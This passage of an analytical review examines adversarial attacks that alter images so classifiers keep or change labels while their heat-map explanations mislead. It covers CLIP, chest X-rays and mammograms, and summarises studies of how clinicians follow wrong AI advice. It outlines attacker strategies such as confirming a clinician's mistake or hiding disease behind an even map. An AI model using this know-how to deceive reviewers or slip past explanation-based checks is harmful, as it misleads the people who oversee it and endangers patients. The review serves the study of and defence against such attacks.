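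The researchers tested the attack on ImageNet photographs with two classifiers, ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B16. They added up the changes in all the heat map's values and divided the sum by the original map's total, so the result can exceed 100%. They did the same with random noise for comparison. The table gives the results for a blending weight of 6%, when the attacker blends in 1% or 10% of the features that counted towards the second choice.

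| Model | Explanation method | Attack, 1% | Noise, 1% | Attack, 10% | Noise, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | gradient | 34.0% | 30.3% | 61.3% | 52.2% |
| | integrated gradients | 21.8% | 25.1% | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| | DeepLIFT SHAP | 17.8% | 21.8% | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| ViT-B16 | gradient | 37.2% | 16.6% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| | integrated gradients | 23.8% | 8.2% | 62.4% | 25.1% |
| | DeepLIFT SHAP | 45.4% | 21.6% | 109.3% | 56.3% |

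On the transformer, the attack changed the maps at least about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18 the difference was small, and with 1% of the features, noise changed two of the three kinds of map more than the attack did. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms noise at equal strength, but their tables do not support this for the faintest changes on ResNet-18, which a reviewer would be least likely to notice.

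With 10% of the features, the model's confidence in the original label changed by 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points on average. The tables do not include the share of pictures that kept their label, so a few labels may have changed even though the average change in confidence was small.

The percentages also measure how much a map changed, not where its bright areas went. EXIAA has no target region, so a large change could mean that the map moved off the dog or only became grainier. The researchers used SSIM to judge how visible the perturbation was, and did not ask people to look at the maps. They also didn't test whether a picture altered for one model changes the maps of another.

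### Vision-language models

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, did test transfer between models. They attacked CLIP, which labels a picture by comparing it with short texts and choosing the closest match. Comparing each patch of the picture with a text also produces a heat map, in which the patches that best match "bench" light up for that label. The attack, X-Shift, makes some patches match a different text, such as "ground", more closely and the remaining patches match it less closely. Another part of the loss keeps "bench" as the best match for the whole picture.

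X-Shift uses gradients at every step, so in practice the attacker needs the model or a copy of it, even though Babadi and Karimipour call the attack "grey-box" and say it needs no access to the model's parameters. CLIP is public, so a copy is easy to get, but needing one makes X-Shift much closer to a white-box attack than to EXIAA.

To measure the change, the researchers compared the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, using the same kind of overlap score as the ADV² tests. Across three versions of CLIP, the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on the MS-COCO photographs and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. On ImageNet, the attack replaced roughly a third of the top patches. On Flickr30k it replaced less than a sixth, which hardly supports the conclusion that an attacker can manipulate these explanations "arbitrarily". The overlap also seems to have been measured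 on the map for the attacker's text, "ground", whereas a reviewer would normally see the map for "bench".

The evidence that X-Shift preserved the labels is weaker than the title suggests. In the main results, no probability changed by more than 0.004, but a change that small doesn't prove that the label stayed the same. Some of the ordinary attacks the researchers ran for comparison changed the label while moving the probabilities by only 0.0014. The researchers report the label directly for two cases, an aeroplane and a cat, and X-Shift preserved it in both.

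Another doubt comes from a test in which Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of the loss meant to change the map. The overlap fell to 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. A lower overlap means a bigger change, so the map changed more without that part, but they conclude the opposite. They also did not compare the attack with random noise of the same strength, so some of the change may come simply from disturbing the picture.

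With that caveat, the transfer results differ clearly between versions of CLIP. The table again gives the overlap, and lower values mean the map changed more.

| Attack computed on | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 | Tested on ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Perturbations computed on ViT-B/32 changed the maps of the other two versions almost as much as its own. Those computed on ViT-L/14, the largest version, had much less effect on the other two. The researchers also tried three other explanation methods on the altered pictures, but they give only sample images for these. They report that these methods tend to produce diffuse maps on CLIP even without an attack, so the samples are weak evidence about transfer.

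CLIP, released in 2021, can only choose among texts it is given. Two 2026 papers attack other parts of the output in newer models, which write their own answers. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* targets the confidence score of four such models, including Gemma-3-12B. The answer stayed the same, character for character, in 11,959 of 12,000 cases. *Say the Same, Act Differently* reports the reverse of an explanation-only attack. In 52.6% of the annotated scenes, altered camera images introduced a collision into a driving model's plan while its written reasons stayed word for word the same. These results make it plausible that an attacker could also change a newer model's heat map or answer without changing the other, but neither paper tests heat maps.

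### What the reviewer does with the wrong map

A wrong explanation can harm the reviewer in different ways, and each makes different demands on the attack.

| Effect on the reviewer | What must stay the same | What the map must highlight | Closest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| distrusts a good model | the right label | something plainly irrelevant | the cloud above the truck |
| acts on the wrong reason | the right label | a credible reason that is not the real one | maps copied from other photographs |
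| trusts a model that relies on a bad reason | the right label and the model's reliance on the bad reason | what the reviewer considers a good reason | none |

Lowering trust is the attacker's easiest goal, because the heat map can highlight almost any irrelevant region. This is an A.1 attack, and the experiments produce the maps it needs. It is less certain that these maps reduce trust, because many heat maps look odd without an attack and a reviewer may blame the explanation method instead of the model. Baniecki and Biecek describe a user study in which trust fell when an explanation mentioned gender or race. That study used written rules describing a whole model, so it shows only that the content of an explanation can affect trust.

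To misdirect an action, the attacker needs type A.1.1, where the explanation suits the label but not the case. In the biopsy example, a map that highlights the edge of the slide would make the doctor suspicious. The highlighted area has to fall on tissue that could be malignant, and the doctor must not already know that it isn't. Dombrowski and colleagues could reproduce almost any map they chose, so an attacker could probably produce such a map. But they picked their target maps at random, and a map taken from a picture of a cat highlights where the cat was, even when it is reproduced for a picture of a dog. Nobody in these studies checked whether a false map was credible for the picture, or asked anyone to act on it.

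For the last effect, suppose a model recognises pandas by the bamboo behind them. An accurate heat map would highlight the bamboo and alert the developer. The attacker therefore alters the photograph so that the map highlights the panda's face. The label is right and the explanation matches the reviewer's reasons, so f(x) = y and A_f(x) ≈ A_h(x). None of the framework's types covers this case, because Vadillo and colleagues start from an image that the model already explains well. Their type A.1.1 is the closest, but it requires an explanation that the reviewer disagrees with.

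To demonstrate this effect, researchers would have to start with a model known to rely on the bamboo. After moving the map, they would have to remove the bamboo from the altered photograph and see whether the label changes. None of these experiments did this. The check is needed because the perturbation might have made the model rely on the face in this one picture, in which case the new map would be accurate.

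The attacker would also have to alter every photograph the developer examines. If the developer tried new photographs, the explanations would highlight the bamboo again. Someone who controls the model can do better by changing the model itself so that its explanations conceal what it relies on for every input.

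## Chest X-rays read by clinicians

None of the researchers who moved heat maps on photographs asked people to act on the result. The evidence is better for people who read medical images. Vadillo and colleagues illustrated their types of attack on a chest X-ray. Other researchers have tested how clinicians respond to altered scans, wrong diagnoses and heat maps, though not to all three together.

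### One X-ray and five attacks

The model in the illustration is COVID-Net, a neural network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, Covid-19 and pneumonia from another cause. Vadillo and colleagues used a pretrained version with an accuracy of 92.6%. Even without an attack, it mislabels about one X-ray in 14, so a clinician who notices a wrong label has no particular reason to suspect an attacker.

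The heat maps come from Grad-CAM, which computes

S = max(0, Σₘ αₘCₘ)

Each Cₘ is a coarse grid over the picture that records where the network found a certain feature. Its weight αₘ is positive if more of that feature would raise the label's score, and negative if more would lower it. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted grids and replaces every negative total with zero. The example below uses invented numbers to show why this matters for the label "normal".

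| | Left lung | Right lung | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grid, weight 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second grid, weight −0.4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Weighted total for "normal" | 2 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Heat map | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The right lung counts strongly against "normal", but on the map it is as dark as the background. A clinician can't tell from the map that part of the X-ray counts against the label, which helps an attacker who wants the model to miss a disease.

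Vadillo and colleagues started from an X-ray of a patient with Covid-19 that the model labelled correctly. In the ordinary attack, they chose only a wrong label. In the other four, they also chose a target map and used full knowledge of the model and Grad-CAM to find a faint perturbation that produced both. The last two columns of the table are predictions about what readers could notice.

| Attack | Label | Where the map is bright | Partly trained reader | Radiologist |
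|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | normal | the centre and right edge, mostly irrelevant areas | the map seems to miss the point | the same, and signs of disease |
| A.3 | normal | the same places as before the attack | a few bright patches are an odd reason for "normal" | signs of disease under the bright patches |
| A.1.1 | Covid-19 | only the right half of the original map | probably nothing | any disease in the left half |
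| A.2.1 | normal | evenly over both lungs | probably nothing | signs of disease |
| A.2.2 | normal | evenly over everything except the lungs | the map avoids the lungs | the same, and signs of disease |

A novice would probably notice nothing in the first four cases. In the last one, they might wonder why the lungs are dark, but only if they know what the colours mean.

The A.3 attack is riskier for the attacker here than it was on skin lesions. The unchanged map still highlights the areas that led the model to diagnose Covid-19, so a radiologist who follows it looks at the evidence against "normal". A less experienced reader could think the same bright patches show where the model checked most carefully. The even map of the A.2.1 attack doesn't direct anyone to the disease.

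In the A.1.1 attack, the diagnosis is right, but a doctor who uses the map to judge how far the disease has spread would underestimate it. Vadillo and colleagues warn that such a misleading map could lead to the wrong treatment.

The illustration uses a single X-ray, so it gives no success rate, and no readers took part.

### Spotting an altered scan

A clinician who could see that someone had altered a scan would distrust both the label and the map. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested whether radiologists can see such alterations, using attacks similar to ADV², which a different group designed. They trained two networks to recognise five findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Some of their perturbations reversed the networks' answers while keeping the heat maps similar. Others kept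 the answers but moved the bright part of the map to a square in the top right corner.

Before the attacks on the answers, the probability that a network gave a higher score to a random X-ray with a finding than to one without it was 0.88. The attacks lowered it to 0.01, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers also attacked a commercial prototype whose internals they could not see, using perturbations computed on their own networks. The same measure dropped by only 8.6%, and the maps hardly changed.

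Two radiologists then tried to pick the altered X-ray in 270 pairs, each an original and an altered version. They had first practised on 150 pairs with the answers given. The radiologist with 15 years of experience was right in 44.8% of pairs, and the one with two years in 23.3%. Guessing would give about 50%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard for experts to spot and suggest that experience may help. The 44.8% score fits the first claim because it is close to guessing, but the 23.3% score is too low to fit it. Someone guessing on 270 pairs has almost no chance of getting only 63 right. If this radiologist answered every time, they must have seen some difference between the pictures and usually mistaken the altered one for the original. Reversing their answers would have scored 76.7%. The perturbations may therefore be more visible than the researchers think, even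 if a clinician would not recognise them as an attack. In practice, a clinician would have no original for comparison.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered mammograms differently, inserting cancerous-looking tissue into images of healthy breasts and removing it from images of breasts with cancer. They trained one network to alter images and another to tell altered images from real ones, which made the first network's results increasingly realistic. They argue that radiologists could easily catch an ordinary adversarial example or a completely different image by checking earlier scans and the patient's notes.

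The researchers tested a diagnostic model on altered versions of 363 images that it had classified correctly. The model's answer changed for 251 (69.1%). It found no cancer in 42 of the 44 images from which the researchers had removed it, but found cancer in only 209 of the 319 healthy images to which they had added it. This difference may be partly because the model already tended to answer "negative", having missed 30 of the 74 real cancers in the test set.

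If the alteration makes the tumour invisible, a model that answers "negative" has arguably read the image correctly but is still wrong about the patient. A radiologist may make the same mistake for the same reason, so the alteration can make f(x) = h(x) ≠ y even when the radiologist would have diagnosed the original image correctly.

Five breast radiologists judged whether 436 images were real or altered, and could also answer that they were unsure. Half of the images were altered. They then studied 100 examples, each showing the original, the altered version and the difference between them, and judged another 440 images.

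| Years of experience | Altered images recognised, before training | After training | Real images recognised, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| less than 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved after the training, although Zhou and colleagues consider it promising. The radiologist with 13 years recognised more altered images but also rejected more real ones, which suggests a greater tendency to answer "altered". The least experienced radiologist became worse at finding altered images. The five radiologists' average accuracy was about 64% both before and after training.

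Experience did not predict success before training either. The best result came from a radiologist with seven years of experience and the worst from the one with 14. Taking longer did not seem to help. In the first mixed set, the radiologists spent between about 7 and 19 seconds per image, and the two slowest had the lowest overall accuracy.

These radiologists were looking for altered images, but clinicians at work usually have no reason to expect any. The detection rates are probably higher than they would be in a hospital. The radiologists also made no diagnoses, so the results do not show how many would have missed a removed tumour or reported an inserted one.

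### Following wrong advice

A clinician may reject a wrong label even if the image looks genuine. Whether they do depends partly on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described this bias in aviation.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. They diagnosed two patients without help, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half also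 saw a heat map with each of the models' answers.

One crudely biased model, described by Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map could highlight something irrelevant, such as the low bone density common at that age. This resembles what the framework calls a total mismatch, which readers with medium expertise should notice.

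The heat maps made little difference. The biased models reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The maps may have helped, but probably not enough to cancel the harm.

One possible reason is that a heat map over the bones doesn't show that the model is using the patient's age. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them. Clinicians may also be used to poor heat maps. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports on a study in which seven heat-map methods were consistently worse than radiologists at locating ten common findings on chest X-rays, even without an attack.

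Two other experiments found much larger differences between right and wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In the other experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed up to eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI assistant that was usually right. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, much like a prototype explanation. Three radiologists had prepared these explanations to look like those of a good AI system, so the cases with wrong advice are close to supported misclassification.

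The table shows how often readers were correct in the three experiments. The tasks differ too much to compare accuracy between them.

| Readers | No advice | Standard model or right advice | Biased model or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, no heat map | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, heat map | 73.0% | 77.4% | 63.9% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, little experience | – | 79.7% | 19.8% |
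| Dratsch and colleagues, moderate experience | – | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experience | – | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| 220 physicians, boxes | – | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| 220 physicians, typical X-ray | – | 85.3% | 26.1% |

One case in the last experiment resembles the attacks on COVID-Net because the wrong advice was "normal". The X-ray showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Of the physicians, 149 of 170 diagnosed the hernia correctly when the assistant named it, but only 10 of 48 did when the assistant answered "normal".

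These large gaps exaggerate the harm of wrong advice, because right advice also helps. Suppose a radiologist would correctly diagnose 60% of cases alone, 85% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 45 points, but wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 20. Jabbour and colleagues measured accuracy without advice, and so did *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which recorded readers' decisions before and after they saw a heat map and an AI verdict. The readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students).

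Explanations can be useful when the model is mostly right. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays averaged 83.8% accuracy with explanations and 79.1% without, with accuracy on X-rays with and without disease weighted equally. Since both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, describes a smaller effect in one of them. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

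An attacker cares more about whether an explanation makes people accept wrong answers. The 220 physicians followed advice faster when it was explained with boxes than with a typical X-ray, whether the advice was right or wrong. But the two groups' accuracy on wrong advice did not differ significantly, and both groups saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show how many physicians would have rejected the wrong advice without one.

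### From bad advice to altered images

Participants in these advice studies all saw unaltered images, and the wrong answers came from imperfect models or from the researchers. But if a perturbation is invisible, clinicians see the same screen whether a bad model or an attacker caused the error, so the studies are good evidence of how clinicians respond to a wrong label.

They provide much less evidence about how often an attacker could make it appear with an explanation as convincing as those the three radiologists prepared.

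The advice in these experiments was also often wrong, in 30% of the later mammograms that Dratsch and colleagues used and in about a quarter of the cases that the 220 physicians saw. An attacker might alter only a single scan in a hospital where the model has worked well for months. Clinicians there may trust the model more than participants trust a system they have just started using. But they could also check more carefully, because their reputation and their patients' health depend on the answer. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

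### Confirming a clinician's mistake

In human error confirmation, the clinician has already made a mistake and the attacker makes the model produce the same wrong answer. Rosenbacke studied this situation without an attacker, in an experiment described in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024). Physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections, and almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it. These cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study. People seldom revise an opinion that nothing contradicts, so this does not prove that the confirmation made the physicians less willing to change their minds. But it does suggest that a clinician's mistake is likely to go uncorrected if the model no longer contradicts it.

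Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's mistaken first estimate, the second estimate tended to be closer to the AI's. Some of this link would appear even if the experts ignored the AI, because an expert who repeated their first estimate would stay close to any AI estimate near it. The experts also became more confident when the AI's estimate agreed with theirs, which is better evidence that the agreement affected them.

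The experts worked against a timer for half of the images. The researchers expected this to strengthen confirmation bias, but the experts' reliance on the AI became less closely linked to their first estimate and increased overall. A hurried clinician may therefore be easier to mislead with any wrong answer, and an attacker would have less need to know what the clinician first thought.

Confirmation can also make the clinician surer of a diagnosis without changing it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports on radiology residents who reassessed mammograms with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their classification, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper describes this as possible "passive reassurance". A doctor reassured this way might not ask a colleague for a second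 opinion.

To confirm a clinician's mistake deliberately, the attacker has to know the true diagnosis, that the clinician has got it wrong, and what the clinician thinks instead. If the only answers are "tumour" and "no tumour", an attacker who knows the first two also knows the clinician's answer. The hardest thing to know is that the clinician is wrong, especially if the clinician has not yet written anything down. The attacker would then have to predict the mistake, for instance from the kinds of tumour that people often miss.

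An attacker who knows only which scans contain tumours can still confirm some of the clinician's mistakes. Suppose 100 scans contain a tumour, the clinician misses 10 of them, and the unaltered model would find them all. If the attacker makes the model answer "no tumour" every time, the model confirms all 10 mistakes but also contradicts 90 correct readings. Automation bias may lead the clinician to accept the model's wrong answer on some of those 90. An attacker who also knew the clinician's first opinions could alter only the 10 missed scans.

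The attack also depends on whether clinicians read the scan before seeing the model's answer. If they see the answer first, they have no opinion for it to confirm, so the attack relies on automation bias. Clinicians who record their own reading first are harder to influence, but the model's answer can then confirm a mistake in that reading.

Vadillo and colleagues define human error confirmation for a reviewer who sees only the input and the label. If the reviewer also sees a heat map, the attacker has to change the map too, because an unchanged one would highlight the tumour the clinician overlooked and might prompt a second look. A map spread evenly over the organ, like the one in the A.2.1 attack on the chest X-ray, would work better for the attacker. Showing the heat map for "tumour" whenever the system answers "no tumour" might also help the clinician find the mistake, unless the attacker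 has altered that map too.

### How reliably experts notice errors

Vadillo and colleagues assume that a highly expert reviewer notices a wrong label unless the input is ambiguous, but they don't claim that every radiologist is that expert. They assign their X-ray illustration to the settings with no, medium or partial expertise (S4 to S6), and to others that don't depend on expertise, but not to the one with high expertise (S7).

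The results above support that caution. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Either the assumption fails, or these radiologists are not highly expert and very few clinicians can be at this task.

Expertise still helps. The most experienced radiologists in that experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. Among the 220 physicians, radiologists also saw a larger difference in usefulness between right and wrong advice than doctors from other specialties. But experience did not predict success in the mammogram test by Zhou and colleagues, so diagnosing a disease seems to be a different skill from recognising an altered image.

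Experts can also miss things that are easy to see when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of them did not notice it. A heat map that draws attention to one part of an X-ray might similarly cause a radiologist to miss something in the rest, although this experiment did not test heat maps.

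The framework treats expertise as a property of a person in a given task, but the same radiologist may find one tumour obvious and another very hard to see. A wrong label for the obvious tumour would probably not deceive the radiologist, whatever the heat map shows. The radiologist may need the model's help with the harder one as much as a reviewer with medium expertise does, so an attacker who can choose which scan to alter would choose that one.

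## Photographs of familiar objects

Photographs of everyday things offer an attacker fewer hard cases than medical scans do, because most people can name a dog, a jeep or an accordion at a glance. Almost everyone has high expertise with such pictures, which is the framework's setting S7.

An arbitrary wrong label, such as "tractor" for a photograph of a dog, will not deceive the reviewer, whatever the heat map shows. The attacker has to pick an incorrect label that the reviewer would accept for the picture.

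Vadillo and colleagues use pictures of two objects and pictures of one object with two defensible names, such as a dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds. Their symbol h(x) allows each reviewer only one class, so it can't express that a person would accept either. A set of acceptable classes, H(x), would be more accurate. The attack then needs a label f(x) that differs from y but belongs to H(x). For a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, H(x) might contain "dog" and "bicycle", but not "tractor".

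### How often a photograph allows two labels

ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in most of these experiments, assigns each photograph one correct class out of 1,000. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, tested how often people would accept a different one. They took photographs that a classifier had mislabelled without any attack and showed each one, with the model's label, to five paid online workers. The workers said whether the class was relevant to the image, and the researchers accepted the label if at least four said yes.

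The classifier ResNet-101 was wrong on 22.69% of the photographs according to ImageNet's labels. When the researchers also counted a prediction as correct if people had accepted it, the error rate fell to 9.47%, so people had accepted about 58% of the supposed mistakes. In most of the examples they print, the picture also contains the predicted object. A label can name part of the object too, such as the wing in a photograph filed under "airliner". The researchers attribute the problem to how ImageNet's makers collected the photographs, because workers checked that each one contained the class in question but not what else it contained.

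At least 13% of the photographs therefore had a second label that people accepted. The real share is probably higher, because nobody asked about other labels for the photographs the model got right. But "relevant" is a weak standard, and a worker who accepts "wing" might still say the picture shows an airliner.

People can agree on how to classify a picture that models classify differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two adversarially trained classifiers confidently choose different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two classes without seeing any model's answer. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time and each classifier's choice about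 half the time.

The two classifiers disagreed about every picture, so they had to match people's choices 50% of the time on average. That makes the result weaker evidence against them than it looks. The fairer comparison is with 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that were not used to create the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, whereas people matched each other 81.3% of the time. An attacker who looks for pictures that models classify differently will thus mostly find ones on which people agree.

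### Heat maps for a dog and a suit

Vadillo and colleagues illustrated both kinds of ambiguity on ResNet-50, a classifier with 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, using Grad-CAM for the explanations. As with the chest X-ray, they chose a label and a target map, then computed a faint perturbation to produce both.

| Photograph | Label they aimed for | Map they aimed for | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog | Kuvasz, white wolf or Labrador retriever | the original map | A.3 |
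| a curly-coated retriever and a suit | suit | bright on the suit | A.2.1 |
| the same | Irish water spaniel | bright on the dog | A.3 |
| the same, as a control | curly-coated retriever, with more confidence | the original map | no attack |

Whether the heat map has to change depends on the kind of ambiguity. When one object has two plausible names, the map can stay the same, because the same white fur and dark nose fit both a Great Pyrenees and a Kuvasz. When the label switches to another object, the map has to move to that object. If the model had predicted "suit" while the map still highlighted the dog, a reviewer who looked at the map would have seen the contradiction.

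The control uses the photograph with two objects, but its perturbation makes the model more confident in the correct label, "curly-coated retriever", and does not change the bright area. Since neither the label nor the explanation becomes wrong, this is not an attack. It shows that a perturbation can make the model favour either object in an ambiguous picture. Vadillo and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may then accept the favoured object as the main one, but they did not test this with people.

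They assign the Great Pyrenees to reviewers with medium or partial expertise, who recognise a dog but not its breed. They assign only the second photograph to reviewers with high expertise. Even with that photograph, "Irish water spaniel" deceives only someone who can't rule that breed out. The "suit" attack doesn't rely on ignorance, since an expert on dogs can see the suit as well as anyone.

The "suit" attack is a supported misclassification (A.2.1), but the framework's list for S7 contains only A.1.1 and A.3 with an ambiguous explanation. This inconsistency arises because the framework allows the reviewer only one class. If that class is "dog", a map highlighting the suit doesn't match the reviewer's reasons. But a reviewer who accepts both classes has separate reasons for each, and the map matches their reasons for "suit".

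Ambiguity also limits the harm an attacker can do, because reviewers will accept only labels that are nearly right. The attack matters only if the choice between those labels has consequences. Suppose a website's filter has to find photographs of weapons, and one shows a knife next to a bowl of fruit. If the model labels it "fruit bowl" and the map highlights the fruit, a hurried moderator may agree and leave the photograph up, because it does show a bowl of fruit. A moderator asked only whether the picture contains a weapon would notice the knife, so the attack also depends on what the reviewer has to decide.

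### Which wrong labels people accept

Stock and Cisse also tested whether people accept the labels of altered photographs. Their untargeted attack on ResNet-101, using pictures from 20 classes, reduced the model's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Five workers again judged each picture, and at least four of them accepted the new label in 22.01% of cases.

That is far below the 58% for the model's ordinary mistakes, although the two figures cover different sets of classes. It is still high, given that nobody chose the labels to be plausible. An untargeted attack probably tends to end at a class that is easy to reach, often a similar object or something else in the picture. In one example, the attack led the model to label a jeep with a red cross an "ambulance".

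In a second condition, the workers saw an explanation produced by LIME instead of the photograph. LIME divides a picture into patches and makes copies of it, here 1,000, with random patches removed. It records the model's output for each copy, then fits a simple formula in which each patch raises or lowers the label's score. The workers saw only the eight patches that raised the score most, with the rest of the picture hidden.

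| | Whole photograph | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate under attack | 92.04% | 92.04% |
| Error rate if accepted labels count as correct | 76.78% | 70.68% |
| Share of attacked pictures whose new label people accepted | 22.01% | 30.80% |

The workers evidently judged only the pictures that the model labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The model had already mislabelled 22.69% of the pictures before the attack, so the pictures they judged make up 77.31 − 7.96 = 69.35 of every 100. Taking 22.01% of 69.35, as the last row does, gives 15.26, which is exactly the difference between 92.04% and 76.78% in the first two rows. That difference is only about 17% of all the errors, which is why the last row may seem not to follow from the others. The same calculation works for the explanations.

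Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations *mitigate* the effect of the attack, because they no longer count a label as a mistake if people find it relevant. But the corrected error rate fell only because people accepted more of the labels that the attack had produced. An attacker who wants reviewers to agree with the model would call this a success, and the explanations increased that success by two-fifths.

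Whether people were deceived depends on the picture. In one, the explanation drew attention to a tripod, so people who then accepted the label "tripod" were arguably correcting an oversight. In others, people were deceived because the visible patches made "torch" or "honeycomb" seem plausible, although neither label seemed right for the whole photograph. The researchers describe both effects but do not count them separately, so either could account for most of the extra acceptance.

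Replacing the picture with eight patches also removes the evidence that would expose a wrong label. Any eight patches might have had a similar effect, but the study included no random patches for comparison. So the 30.80% is a poor estimate of what happens when a reviewer sees a heat map next to the full photograph.

Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence because their participants always saw the photograph. On adversarial pictures from everyday categories, people who saw only the label and confidence score with the photograph correctly rejected about 71% of the labels and accepted the rest. People shown heat maps did no worse, and those shown similar pictures rejected 75.07%. An unmanipulated explanation therefore does not seem to help the attacker when the object is familiar and the photograph stays visible.

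People may not have learned much about the model from the heat maps. One group saw maps from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. Over natural and adversarial pictures together, this group averaged 72.06%, almost the same as the 72.58% with Grad-CAM. If reviewers of everyday photographs pay so little attention to a map's specific details, an attacker gains little by preserving them, and the choice of label matters much more. However, unlike the map of the suit, none of these maps was designed to support a particular wrong label.

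Some of the accepted labels may reflect gaps in knowledge, since ImageNet also includes birds that many people can't name. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each picture whether they knew the class. Participants who saw only the confidence score were right on 73.07% of the pictures from classes they said they knew and 69.89% of the others. The comparison relies on self-reports, and everyone had first seen a definition and three sample images, which would have narrowed the gap. Still, knowing the class protected people less than one would expect from the framework.

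Ambiguity explains some of the remaining mistakes. The researchers examined unaltered photographs on which the model was only moderately confident and which people had misjudged after seeing similar pictures as an aid. About 63% of these had debatable ImageNet labels. In such cases the reviewer disagrees with the data set's label for y but isn't obviously wrong.

The perturbations were also fairly strong, at up to 16 steps out of 255 per pixel value, because weaker ones often stopped working when the researchers saved the picture as a JPEG. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people tried to spot altered pictures, and its example of a highly perturbed image used only 8 steps. Some of Nguyen's participants may have rejected a label because the picture looked odd, in which case fainter perturbations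 might have deceived more of them.

Both experiments used attacks that did not target the explanation. More recent studies have not filled this gap. Reznik and colleagues did not show people a model's labels or explanations, and Fan and colleagues manipulated written explanations but left the input unchanged. No published experiment seems to have shown people a photograph altered to produce both a defensible wrong label and a matching heat map. A useful experiment would take photographs containing two objects, make the model label the less important one, and compare a heat map that highlights that object with an unchanged map. Researchers should ask people both whether the label is relevant and what else the photograph shows, to find out whether they missed the more important object.

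### Anticipating the model's mistakes

In another experiment, explanations did help people with a model's errors. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, used unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 confidently mislabels. The researchers call these "natural adversarial images", but they are difficult inputs rather than adversarial examples in the sense of deliberately altered images.

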